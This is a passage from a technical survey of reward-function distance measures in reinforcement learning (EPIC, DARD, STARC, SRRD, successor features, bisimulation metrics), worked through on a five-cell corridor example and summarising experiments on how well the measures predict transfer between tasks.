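where S′ is now the outcome of taking action a in state s. V(s) is the *value* of state s, meaning the expected discounted return from s onward under some fixed policy. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping disappears because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s), which cancels it exactly. The result is the number of points by which taking action a once, and following the fixed policy afterwards, beats following the fixed policy from the start. Any fixed policy will do, and Skalse and colleagues use one that acts at random.

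For the function that rewards the impossible jump, every expected reward and every value is zero, so its canonical form is zero. The same is true of the function that penalizes the jump, so the STARC distance between the two is 0.

### The corridor distances again

When the reward is 1 at a goal cell, the two terms containing γ in DARD's canonicalization depend only on S″, so they cancel. This leaves 1 if the step reaches the goal, minus the chance that a random action would have reached it. The table compares DARD with EPIC and with a STARC distance that uses VAL, a random policy, a discount factor of 0.9 and L2 norms. All 15 possible steps have equal weight, and the STARC distances are halved to match EPIC's scale.

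| Goal cells | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

DARD puts neighboring goals farther apart than goals at opposite ends. It compares alternatives one step ahead, and an agent between two neighboring goals has to choose one or the other, so their rewards conflict. An agent can't choose between cells 1 and 5 in a single step, so DARD treats those goals as uncorrelated.

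VAL accounts for longer-term consequences. From almost anywhere, moving left is good for an agent seeking either cell 1 or cell 2, so these goals are closest under VAL. The distance does not keep rising with physical separation. Goals 2 and 4 call for opposite moves at cells 2, 3 and 4, where the choice matters a lot for both, whereas the choices that matter most for goals 1 and 5 are at opposite ends of the corridor.

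Using minus the distance to the goal as the reward again gives different results. Under STARC, the distance rewards for cells 4 and 5 are only 0.20 apart, while the two encodings of goal 5 (1 at the goal, and minus the distance to it) are 0.29 apart. These two encodings have the same best policy but rank other policies differently. For example, standing in cell 3 earns the same as standing in cell 4 when the reward is 1 in cell 5, but the distance reward is higher in cell 4. Because STARC considers the ranking of all policies, taking the dynamics into account doesn't settle how a programmer should encode a goal before comparing it with others.

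### Soundness and completeness

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved bounds for distances above zero. J_A(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward A. If reward B ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, someone optimizing B might move from π₁ to π₂. The loss under A is then J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂), and it makes sense to compare this loss with the range of A, the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

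A distance d is *sound* if some constant U guarantees that

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U × (range of A) × d(A, B)

for all such rewards and policies. It is *complete* if some positive constant L guarantees that for any two rewards there is at least one such pair of policies with

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≥ L × (range of A) × d(A, B).

Every STARC distance is sound and complete. Soundness means that a small distance rules out large losses, and completeness means that a large distance implies that a large loss is possible. Completeness also requires the distance to be 0 when each reward on its own gives all policies the same return.

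The proof can be understood geometrically by counting how often a policy takes each step, with later steps counting for less. The return is the sum of each step's count times its reward, so a policy is a point in a space of counts, and a reward function is a direction in which the return grows. If two normalized canonical rewards are close, their returns are close for every policy, so optimizing one instead of the other loses little return. The lower bound uses the fact that the points policies can reach include a small ball. If rewards A and B point in different directions, the ball contains two points that have the same return under B but different returns under A, and the difference under A grows with the angle between the rewards.

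Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. For distances d₁ and d₂, completeness means the worst possible relative loss is at least L₁ × d₁, and soundness means it is at most U₂ × d₂. So d₁ is at most (U₂/L₁) × d₂, and swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. In this sense STARC leaves little room for improvement. But the constants depend on the environment and may be large, and two STARC distances can still rank pairs of goals differently.

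The guarantees also concern arbitrary pairs of policies. The two encodings of goal 5 are 0.29 apart, so some pair of policies must show a loss, but the best policy for one encoding loses nothing under the other. A large STARC distance between a training goal and a test goal means that the two goals rank some behaviors differently, but those may not include the behavior that the agent learned.

### Why EPIC is not sound

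EPIC's regret bound resembles soundness, but it scales the loss by the typical size of reward A over all steps rather than by the range of returns that policies can achieve under A. Rewards on impossible steps can make that size large while the range of returns stays tiny.

Suppose two reward functions both give 1 for the impossible jump from cell 1 to cell 5. One also gives 0.01 for each step that ends in cell 5, and the other gives 0.01 for each step that ends in cell 1. With γ = 0.9 and all 75 steps equally weighted, their EPIC distance is about 0.017, because the shared jump reward dominates the correlation. An agent that pursues the second reward goes to cell 1 and gets nothing under the first, the worst result possible. The regret bound still holds but is too loose to be useful, because it allows a loss of about 41 when the agent could get at most 0.09. The STARC distance is 0.86, the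 same as without the jump.

Skalse and colleagues generalize this construction to every environment by shrinking two opposite goals and adding the same large reward, which no policy can affect, to both. They also show that EPIC is not complete. In their example, two reward functions give reward for only one action in one state, and that action has two possible outcomes. One function gives more reward for the first outcome, and the other gives more for the second. Whatever the dynamics, each function's return is a positive number times how often the agent takes that action, so both rank all policies identically, but EPIC still assigns them a positive distance.

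These counterexamples also matter less for the hand-written goals of a transfer study than for learned rewards. A reward function that depends only on the cell the agent reaches gives the same reward for a jump from cell 1 to cell 5 as for the ordinary step from cell 4 to cell 5.

### The test on 49,152 reward pairs

To test the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. An action typically had about five likely outcomes. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward of each pair toward the other in 16 stages, which gave 49,152 comparisons. They needed the intermediate stages because two random rewards are almost always nearly uncorrelated, so there would otherwise have been hardly any close pairs.

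For each pair of rewards, they found the best policy for each one and measured how much it lost under the other, as a share of the other's range. They averaged the two losses and computed how strongly each of 223 distances correlated with the average. The distances differed in their canonicalizations and in the norms used for normalizing and measuring.

| Canonicalization | L2 norms | L1 norms | Best combination of norms |
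|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The L2 column contains the original versions of EPIC and DARD. VAL beat EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, but its lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.043 when each uses its best norms. EPIC and DARD improve most with norms that weight each step by its probability, which is another way to remove impossible steps. The highest score, 0.876, came from a variant that adjusts for values and then applies weighted norms of this kind. It isn't a STARC distance because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. Among the normalized versions of VAL, which are equivalent up to constants in theory, correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873.

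The setup favors methods that ignore impossible steps, because every conceivable step received a random reward, including the great majority that almost never occur. EPIC averaged over all of them. Rewards that depend only on the state reached would probably narrow the gap. The correlations also pool near and far pairs, so they don't show how well any of these distances ranks pairs that are all far apart, as the goals in a transfer study are supposed to be.

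### When the data contain few steps

Even a distance with a good formula needs rewards for enough steps to estimate its averages. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's estimator divides the sum of the rewards it finds by the number there would be if no steps were missing, so gaps in the data distort its averages.

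They illustrate the effect with eight states and a reward of 1 for every step, then add random shaping with potentials of up to 20. Canonicalization should return the same number whatever the potentials are. Over 1,000 random draws, EPIC's estimate for one step had a standard deviation of 0 when the data contained every step, 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing. DARD's estimates varied less, but DARD uses only steps close to the one it is canonicalizing, so it is sensitive to which of those steps are in the data.

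SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) starts from DARD's local averages and replaces the troublesome last one with an average over all the steps in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. In six of its eight terms, the next states follow from the starting states under the real dynamics, so the data are likely to contain those steps. If nearly all such steps are present, the remaining shaping, relative to the size of the reward, is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward.

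Experiments on 20 × 20 versions of Gridworld and Bouncing Balls compared samples from a reward and from a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was 0. As the data grew from 1 to 2,000 episodes, SRRD approached 0 faster than DARD, and DARD generally faster than EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent positions, less than 10% of conceivable steps appeared in the data, and EPIC did hardly better than comparing the rewards without canonicalization.

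A second experiment used each distance to identify which agent had produced a set of behavior, by comparing reward functions written by hand or inferred from the agents' actions. It covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, and four kinds of reward. Of the 28 combinations, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. With the game score as reward in StarCraft II, SRRD was 76.5% accurate, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. Its advantage was usually smaller for inferred rewards, which may contain distortions other than potential shaping.

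SRRD solves a problem that arises when the reward is available only as a list of recorded values, which is rare for hand-written goals. The SRRD paper also objects that STARC's value functions take much more computation than averaging over samples. The extra computation matters in large environments, but less in a corridor or small maze, where a computer can solve for the values exactly.

### Comparing best policies or rankings

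STARC requires agreement on all policies, while a transfer study may need agreement only on the best one. *Best-response distance* measures this narrower agreement directly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an observer who watches someone learn a task and tries to infer the learner's reward. The observer estimates the reward at every step, and the distance adds up the true reward lost by acting optimally for each estimate instead of for the true reward.

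They describe the best-response distance as the weakest of their measures, since it depends only on which behavior is best under a reward. Stricter measures compare policies that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best, or compare the reward values themselves. The choice of measure matters when all that is known about the learner is that its average loss per step approaches zero. An observer can then keep the best-response distance small by guessing that the learner's most recent action is the best one. On the stricter measures, no method can prevent the error from growing in proportion to the number of steps, because behavior that ends up optimal shows which action is best but not how the others compare.

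In the corridor with six-step episodes, an agent that heads for cell 5 does as well as possible whether the reward is 1 at cell 5 or minus the distance to cell 5, so the two encodings count as the same goal. If the reward of 1 is in cell 4 instead, the agent collects 1 point out of a possible 6 as it passes through. If the reward is in cell 5 and the agent heads for cell 4, it gets 0 out of 5. Unlike EPIC and STARC, the measure is therefore not symmetric, and the result depends on which goal was used for training.

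The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares rankings instead of rewards. It is mainly used to check whether a reward function ranks trajectories (recorded runs of an agent) in the order that a person would. It measures agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and adjusts for ties. The result runs from −1 to 1. The coefficient can also measure how similar two goals are by comparing how their reward functions rank the same trajectories.

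In each of the four corridor trajectories, the agent walks from cell 3 to a different cell (1, 2, 4 or 5) and stays there. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the coefficient is 0.26 for goals 1 and 2 and −0.33 for goals 1 and 5. With minus the distance to the goal as the reward, the values are 0.67 and −1. The coefficient between the two encodings of goal 5 is 0.71, because the reward of 1 gives the same return to the three trajectories that miss the goal. Other trajectories would give other values, so a study that reports the coefficient also has to report which trajectories it ranked.

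### One environment or all of them

A dynamics-aware distance depends on the environment. Suppose a passage connects the two ends of the corridor, so that a step left from cell 1 leads to cell 5 and a step right from cell 5 leads to cell 1. Goals 1 and 5 are now neighbors, and their STARC distance falls from 0.86 to 0.68. Their EPIC distance stays at 0.79.

EPIC does not depend on the environment's dynamics, which is useful when meta-RL training varies the dynamics from task to task, because the distance between two goals is then the same in every task. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC with the dynamics of the environment in which the agent will be evaluated. They do not see the dependence on dynamics as a serious limitation, since VAL requires only samples of what the actions do.

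That advice is easy to follow in a transfer study with one fixed environment. If the test changes both the environment and the goal, a STARC distance computed in the test environment measures how much the two goals conflict there, but not how much the agent's old routes still help. For example, swapping the controls leaves the STARC distance between goals 1 and 5 at 0.86, because the same moves are still available through different actions, but an agent that has memorized its actions will walk the wrong way.

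## When is a test reward unrelated to a whole set of training rewards?

The distances so far compare two reward functions at a time. A larger distance does not always mean a newer held-out goal, because the largest distance is between a reward and its opposite, which follows completely from the original. For example, "avoid cell 5" gives −1 for every step that ends in cell 5, and "reach cell 5" gives 1 for the same steps. Their EPIC distance is 1, but changing the sign of one function gives the other.

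Unrelated rewards have a correlation of zero, which is the middle of the scale. A STARC distance with L2 norms is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the canonical rewards. Halving this distance made it match EPIC in the corridor.

| Relation between the rewards | Correlation | EPIC | STARC with L2 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
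| Opposite | −1 | 1 | 2 |

These scales measure how much two rewards conflict, so distances above the middle are still meaningful. An agent that pursues the opposite reward does as badly as possible on the original. For novelty, though, a correlation of −1 is as far from "unrelated" as a correlation of 1. The squared correlation ignores the sign and gives the share of the variation in one reward that a rescaled copy of the other accounts for. The rewards for two different goal cells in the corridor have a correlation of −0.25, so that share is only about 6%.

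A correlation of zero rules out only a linear relation. Suppose one reward is the number of the new cell and another is the square of its distance from cell 3, so cells 1 to 5 give 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 under the second reward. The two rewards have a correlation of zero and an EPIC distance of 0.71. But an agent that has learned to walk to cell 5 for the first reward also earns the most it can from the second.

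### Estimation noise

Outside toy environments, researchers estimate these distances from samples, and the error can be large. *STARC* includes a test in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with 11 continuous state dimensions. The true reward is minus the distance from fingertip to target, minus a penalty for large actions. Skalse and colleagues compared it with four rewards whose relation to it they knew at least roughly.

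| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| The true reward plus a weaker pull toward a second target | small | 1.26 |
| A random linear function of the step | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, which Skalse and colleagues consider enough for ranking rewards. They attribute the inflated distances to summing over absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. That would explain the estimate for the shaped copy, which is too large, but not the one for the reversed reward, which is too small. A likelier explanation is that each canonical reward has its own error, partly from the neural network that estimates the values, and that independent errors weaken any correlation, positive or negative.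 The estimates correspond to a correlation of 0.60 instead of 1 for the shaped copy and −0.46 instead of −1 for the reversed reward, so both distances have moved toward 1.41, the distance at zero correlation.

On the theoretical scale, an estimate of 1.26 would suggest that the reward with a second target is almost unrelated to the true reward, even though the second target has only a fifth of the weight of the first. A study that estimates distances therefore needs a noise baseline from the same estimator. It can measure the distances from a training reward to a shaped copy of itself, to its negative and to a batch of random rewards, then compare the test reward's distance with these. An unshaped copy is a poor substitute for the shaped one, because the estimator can make the same errors on two identical functions.

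The size of the noise depends heavily on the method. EPIC's error in the PointMass test by Gleave and colleagues was under 0.001. It was probably lower partly because EPIC averages known rewards over sampled steps, while this version of STARC also has to learn the value of every state. Reacher is also a harder environment than PointMass, where a point moves along a line.

### Why random rewards are nearly uncorrelated

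Reward functions can be represented as vectors. Two random vectors in a plane can easily point in similar directions, but in a space with many dimensions they almost never do. Their correlation is a sum of many products, about half of them negative, so the products mostly cancel. In d dimensions, the typical size of the correlation is 1/√d.

The number of dimensions that matter for ranking policies is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, which is 10 in the corridor. Two random rewards in the corridor therefore typically have a correlation of about 0.32, positive or negative, and roughly two thirds of pairs fall between 0.58 and 0.81 on EPIC's scale. The random environments in *STARC* have 32 states and 4 actions, so they have 96 dimensions, which narrows the range to between 0.67 and 0.74. With 10,000 dimensions, the range is 0.70 to 0.71.

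In a large environment, then, almost any two goals written independently will be about 0.71 apart. This distance shows that the goals are neither equivalent nor opposite, but it is weak evidence that the test goal is new in any way that matters to the agent, since even goals in adjacent cells of the 100-cell corridor are that far apart. The evidence is stronger if the same measure gives clearly lower distances between goals that the researcher considers related.

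### From one training reward to many

A training set contains many rewards, so a study needs a rule for combining the test reward's distances from them. Suppose training puts the goal in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the corridor, with a reward of 1 at the goal, and the test reward is "avoid cell 5". Its correlation with each training reward is 0.25, so its EPIC distance from each is 0.61 and it looks fairly new. But the four training rewards add up to 1 in every cell except cell 5, where they add up to 0. That sum is "avoid cell 5" plus a constant, and canonicalization removes the constant, so the canonicalized test reward equals the canonicalized sum of the training rewards.

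The average distance to the training rewards is a bad summary because even an exact repeat of a training goal has a high average. The goal in cell 4 is at distance 0 from itself and 0.79 from each of the other three training goals, so its average is 0.59, almost the same as for "avoid cell 5".

The distance to the nearest training reward can show that a test reward repeats a training reward, but it misses test rewards that combine several, and this problem gets worse as the environment grows. For example, in a corridor of 100 cells with training goals in the first 99, the reward "avoid cell 100" is at distance 0.70 from every training reward, even though it equals their sum up to a constant.

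To account for combinations of training rewards, a researcher can measure the test reward's distance to their *span*, the set of all their weighted sums. Regression finds the weighted sum that correlates most strongly with the test reward, and the Pearson formula turns that correlation into a distance. Because the weights can be negative, the best correlation is never below zero, so the distance runs from 0 to 0.71. The natural meaning of "unrelated to the whole training set" is a distance of 0.71, which occurs exactly when the test reward has zero correlation with every training reward, and therefore with every weighted sum of them.

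Allowing negative multipliers makes the span very broad. "Reach cell 5" equals minus the sum of the four training rewards, up to a constant, so its distance to the span is 0, although the agent was never rewarded for reaching cell 5 in training. If only positive multipliers are allowed, the closest match to "reach cell 5" is a single training goal, at a distance of 0.79. The table also includes a reward of 1 for every step that changes the agent's cell. All distances are EPIC distances that weight every combination of state, action and next state equally.

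| Test reward | Average | Nearest | Positive combinations | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 4 (a repeat) | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid cell 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach cell 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Change cells | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Only the reward for changing cells is unrelated to the whole set, although "reach cell 5" is farther from each individual training reward. The four training rewards span every reward that depends only on the cell the agent reaches, so a reward for reaching any particular cell would be related to them.

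Span distance needs its own baseline because the span grows with the training set. If training uses k random rewards in a space of d dimensions, their best linear combination has a correlation of about √(k/d) with a new random reward. With 24 training rewards in 96 dimensions, the correlation is about 0.5, so even a random test reward has a span distance of about 0.5. With 96 independent training rewards, the span distance is 0 for every test reward.

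### Successor features

The span matters for transfer because returns add up in the same way as rewards. If a test reward is the sum of two training rewards, any policy's return on the test reward is the sum of its returns on those two. We can therefore calculate a policy's return on any reward in the span from its returns on the training rewards, without running it again.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for environments whose dynamics stay fixed while the reward changes. They write the reward as

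r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w,

where φ is a list of *features* of the step and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The features are the same for all tasks, and the weights specify the goal. The *successor features* ψ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Multiplying them by the weights gives the policy's expected return, ψ · w. As *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) restates it, this works for any weights, including those of tasks that the agent has never seen.

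In the corridor, the features can be five numbers, 1 for the cell that the agent enters and 0 for the rest, so the weights are the rewards of the five cells. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that walks from cell 3 to cell 1 and stays there has successor features (9, 1, 0, 0, 0). The 1 is for cell 2, which it enters on the first step, and the 9 is the sum 0.9 + 0.81 + … for cell 1 on all later steps. This walk is worth 9 if the reward is in cell 1, 1 if it is in cell 2, and 0 if the task is to avoid cell 5.

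An agent with several old policies can use *generalized policy improvement* to choose actions in a new task. In each state, it calculates what it would earn by taking each available action once and then following each of its old policies, and it takes the action with the highest result. Barreto and colleagues proved that, from every state, this does at least as well as the best of the old policies. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, the shortfall is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can also do better than all its old policies, because it can switch between them along the way.

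Suppose an agent has learned to walk to each of cells 1 to 4 and stay there. If the new task is to avoid cell 5, none of the old policies enters that cell, and the combined policy is optimal. If the new task is to reach cell 5, the agent moves there only from cell 4. Stepping right from cell 4 earns 1 before any old policy leads the agent back, so it takes that step, and the same calculation keeps it in cell 5. But the agent starts in cell 3, where taking any action and then following any old policy earns 0. It has no reason to move, and if it stays there, it earns none of the 9 available points. Both test rewards are in the span, so the agent can evaluate its old policies correctly for both tasks, but none of those policies is good for reaching cell 5.

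### The transfer bound

A second theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

Here w holds the weights of the test task, w_j holds those of training task j, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. Because of the minimum, the guarantee depends on the distance from the test task to the nearest training task, so adding training tasks tightens it only if one of them is nearer.

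In the corridor, "avoid cell 5" and "reach cell 5" are both √2 from every training task, and the bound on the loss is 28.3 for each. No policy can earn more than 10, so the bound is uninformative for both, although the actual loss is 0 for "avoid cell 5" and can be total for "reach cell 5". For two rewards of 1 or less with these features, the bound rules out the worst outcome only when the weights are less than 0.5 apart.

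The gap between weights also depends on the scale of the rewards, which EPIC and STARC remove. If the test reward is 100 in cell 4, the nearest training task is 99 away. The bound is then 1,980, which is more than the maximum return of 1,000, even though the policy already learned for cell 4 is optimal.

Barreto and colleagues point out that placing training tasks so densely that every possible w has a training task nearby would guarantee good performance on every task. This is feasible with a few features. With three weights between −1 and 1, it takes at least 123 training tasks to put every possible test task within 0.25 of one of them. With twelve weights, the minimum is about 50 billion.

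Their first experiment is close to the three-weight case. An agent crosses four rooms to a goal and picks up or avoids objects of three classes. The researchers drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in a row. The method's average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies. That second method earned about twice as much as an agent that learned without reuse. Because all the tasks came from the same range, later ones increasingly had close neighbors among the earlier ones. The result is good evidence of transfer to new mixtures of familiar rewards, but not of transfer to unrelated rewards.

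The second experiment trained a simulated arm to reach 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other 8 also improved during training. The bound can't explain this, because each task's weights were 1 for its own target and 0 for the other 11. The weights of every test task were therefore √2 from those of every training task, wherever the targets lay on the table. The features offer a better explanation, because they were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so training also taught the agent how its movements changed its distance to the test targets. The researchers also gave the agent the weights of each test task, so it had nothing to find out by exploring.

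### Rewards that the features cannot express

The theorem covers only rewards that are linear in the features, which *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes as a practical limitation for arbitrary rewards. Barreto and colleagues do not consider the assumption restrictive, because the reward itself can always be one of the features. This works for a reward known in advance, but a held-out reward is supposed to be unknown during training.

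In the corridor, the reward for changing cells is not linear in the five cell features. Agents built on successor features, such as the one Grigsby and colleagues tested, can estimate the weights of a new task by regression on the rewards they observe. An agent that did this after taking each of the 15 possible steps equally often would get a weight of 2/3 for cells 2, 3 and 4 and 1/3 for the two end cells. With these weights, it would have no reason to leave cell 3, where standing still earns nothing.

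Measuring the gap between tasks without using features avoids the problem of expressing the reward, but the measure can be very coarse. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019) define the gap as the largest difference between two tasks' rewards for any state and action. In the corridor, this gap is 1 between each training goal and "avoid cell 5", whose reward is the sum of the training rewards. It is also 1 between each training goal and the reward for changing cells, which is unrelated to all the training rewards.

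## How do transfer and meta-learning researchers measure task similarity?

EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions in one environment. Transfer learning researchers often have to compare whole tasks, because the environment changes along with the goal. They want to know how much training an agent on a *source task* will help it learn a *target task*. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) surveys the measures they use. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal name for a task.

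The taxonomy separates *model-based* measures, which compare the descriptions of two tasks, from *performance-based* measures, which compare what a learner achieves on them. Researchers can compute a model-based measure before any transfer, but most such measures require full knowledge of the dynamics and rewards. Performance-based measures require less knowledge in advance, but researchers have to run part or all of the training first.

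### Comparing the models of two tasks

Some model-based measures look at only one part of a task. One method trains a model to predict the next state in one task and measures the model's error in the other. In the corridor this error is zero for any two goals, because the dynamics are the same. Measures that compare only rewards, the group in which Visús and colleagues place EPIC, miss changes in dynamics, such as swapped controls. *Compliance*, the probability that the source task would produce the steps and rewards recorded in the target task, reflects both dynamics and rewards. For any two goal cells in the corridor, 9 of the 15 possible steps earn the same reward, so compliance is 0.6 if every step counts equally.

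*Bisimulation metrics* also take into account what happens after the step. They treat two states as close if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to next states that are themselves close. For a state s in task A and a state t in task B, the distance is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R_A(s, a) − R_B(t, a)| + γ W(P_A(s, a), P_B(t, a)) ],

where R is the expected reward and P the probabilities of the next states. W is the *earth mover's distance*, the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another when moving a probability p between two states costs p times the distance between them. Suppose "right" always takes the agent from cell 3 to cell 4 in task A but works only half the time in task B. Half of the probability on A's cell 4 then pairs with B's cell 4 and the other half with B's cell 3, so W is the average of d(4, 4) and d(4, 3).

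Because d appears on both sides, a computer starts with every distance at zero and repeats the update until the distances stop changing. In the corridor, let task A have its goal in cell 4 and task B in cell 5, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9. An agent that stays in cell 4 earns 1 more per step in A than in B, so the distance between the two copies of cell 4 solves d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives 10, the largest distance possible. The two copies of the starting cell are also 10 apart, because the first step right already earns different rewards. If the goals are in cells 1 and 5, the first step earns nothing in either task, and the copies of the starting cell are only 9 apart. The metric therefore puts goals at opposite ends of the corridor slightly closer together than neighboring goals, because it depends on the behavior that separates the two rewards most, and the agent can reach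 cell 4 sooner than either end.

The best achievable returns from states s and t differ by at most their bisimulation distance d(s, t), because the first term of the distance bounds the difference in the first reward and the second term bounds the difference in everything later. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) extends this to whole tasks, showing that the best returns from any state in two tasks differ by at most the distance between the tasks divided by 1 − γ. The proof treats the task as part of the state, so that all the tasks form one large environment, and then applies the known bound for two states of a single environment.

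*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses such bounds to reduce how much an agent needs to explore. The agent is optimistic, meaning it assumes that actions it has rarely tried have high returns, and so it tries them. The method caps these assumed returns using the distance between the new task and an old one. If an action was worth 5 in the old task and the distance between the tasks limits the change to 1, the action is worth at most 6 in the new task. An agent that already has an action worth 7 can skip it. The cap is never below the action's true value, so it cannot make the agent overlook the best action.

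The bound is too loose to help in the corridor. From cell 3, the best return is 9 whether the goal is in cell 1 or cell 5, so the actual difference is 0, but the bound allows a difference of 9. The two tasks differ despite their equal returns, because their goals require opposite moves.

### From pairs of states to one number

A bisimulation metric gives a distance for every pair of states, so researchers who want a distance between tasks have to combine the pairwise distances into one number. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any state to its closest match in the other task. The Kantorovich distance is the earth mover's distance between the two tasks' states, with equal probability on every state within a task.

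Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such distances predict transfer. Their metric, SS2, matches actions as well as states, comparing each action with the most similar action in the other state. In the corridor, this makes goal 1 a mirror image of goal 5. Cell 1 pairs with cell 5 and "left" pairs with "right", so the distance between the tasks is practically zero, whereas EPIC gives 0.79 and STARC gives 0.86. Which distance is more useful depends on whether the agent can relabel its moves. If it can, it has nothing new to learn; otherwise, it has to reverse everything it does.

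The experiments used 9 × 9 and 13 × 13 mazes with random obstacles, in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. In each of eight conditions, the team trained agents on 100 source mazes and transferred each agent's *Q-values* to one target maze, copying them from the most similar source state. Q-values are the returns an agent expects from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. With SS2 matching both states and actions, the new agents started at 84% to 87% of the best possible speed. The best method using an earlier bisimulation metric, which requires the actions to correspond in advance, reached 14% to 46%.

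The single-number distances did much worse. If greater distance meant worse transfer, the two would have a strong negative correlation, but with all conditions pooled, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21 across metrics and transfer methods. Some were clearly negative within a single condition, the lowest about −0.49. Only one combination of metric, transfer method and summary gave a negative correlation in all eight conditions (−0.07 to −0.34), and its pooled correlation was 0.12. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that transfer with SS2 worked so well from every source that there was little difference left to predict. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 100 also inflated the earlier metric's distances without changing how well transfer worked. Every task was a walk between opposite corners of a maze, so the experiment is weak evidence about pairs of tasks that differ more. Still, it is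 a reason for caution about any study that reports a single distance between tasks without checking it against behavior.

The distances also depend on how a programmer describes the task. Ashcraft and colleagues found that SS2 values differ with whether the description includes moves into an obstacle, as actions that leave the agent in place, or omits them. The same choice arises at both ends of the corridor.

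### Comparing what a learner achieves

Performance-based measures use the results of learning instead of a description of the tasks. Some compare the solutions of the two tasks. Carroll and Seppi proposed several measures in 2005, including the average squared difference between the tasks' Q-values and the average squared difference between their rewards. They also counted the states on which the two solutions agree. Ashcraft and colleagues describe this as the number of states with the same policy, while Visús and colleagues describe it as the number with the same highest value.

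| Goal cells | Cells with a shared best action | Cells with the same best return | Average squared difference in Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.61 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.45 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 5.90 |

The two ways of counting agreement, by best action and by best return, can disagree. For goals 1 and 2, the agent should go left from cells 3, 4 and 5 in both tasks, but its best returns from those cells differ. In cells 1 and 2, the best returns are equal but the best actions differ. The average squared difference between rewards, which the table omits, is 0.4 for every pair of goals. Q-values track the distance between goals better, but they depend on the scale of the reward, a dependence that EPIC and STARC remove.

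The remaining performance-based measures calculate the *reuse gain*, the benefit of starting with knowledge from the source task instead of from scratch. These include the *jumpstart* (the advantage at the start of training), the time saved before learning levels off, and the improvement in final performance. A learner with several old policies can also estimate the gain during training by running each policy for a few episodes and comparing the average rewards.

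Different measures of gain can have opposite signs for the same pair of tasks. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to cell 4 and stay there, and the reward moves to cell 5. The agent earns nothing in a six-step episode, while a beginner that moves at random earns 0.81 on average, so the jumpstart is negative. But if the episode has no time limit, an agent that first walks to cell 4 and then moves at random finds cell 5 in 13 steps on average, compared with 21 for a beginner, so the gain in search speed is positive.

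Visús and colleagues consider reuse gain the best measure of similarity in principle, because they define tasks as similar when transferring knowledge between them is beneficial. They add that this similarity may have nothing to do with the tasks' structure. Reuse gain is impractical for choosing a source task, because researchers can measure it only after running the transfer experiment.

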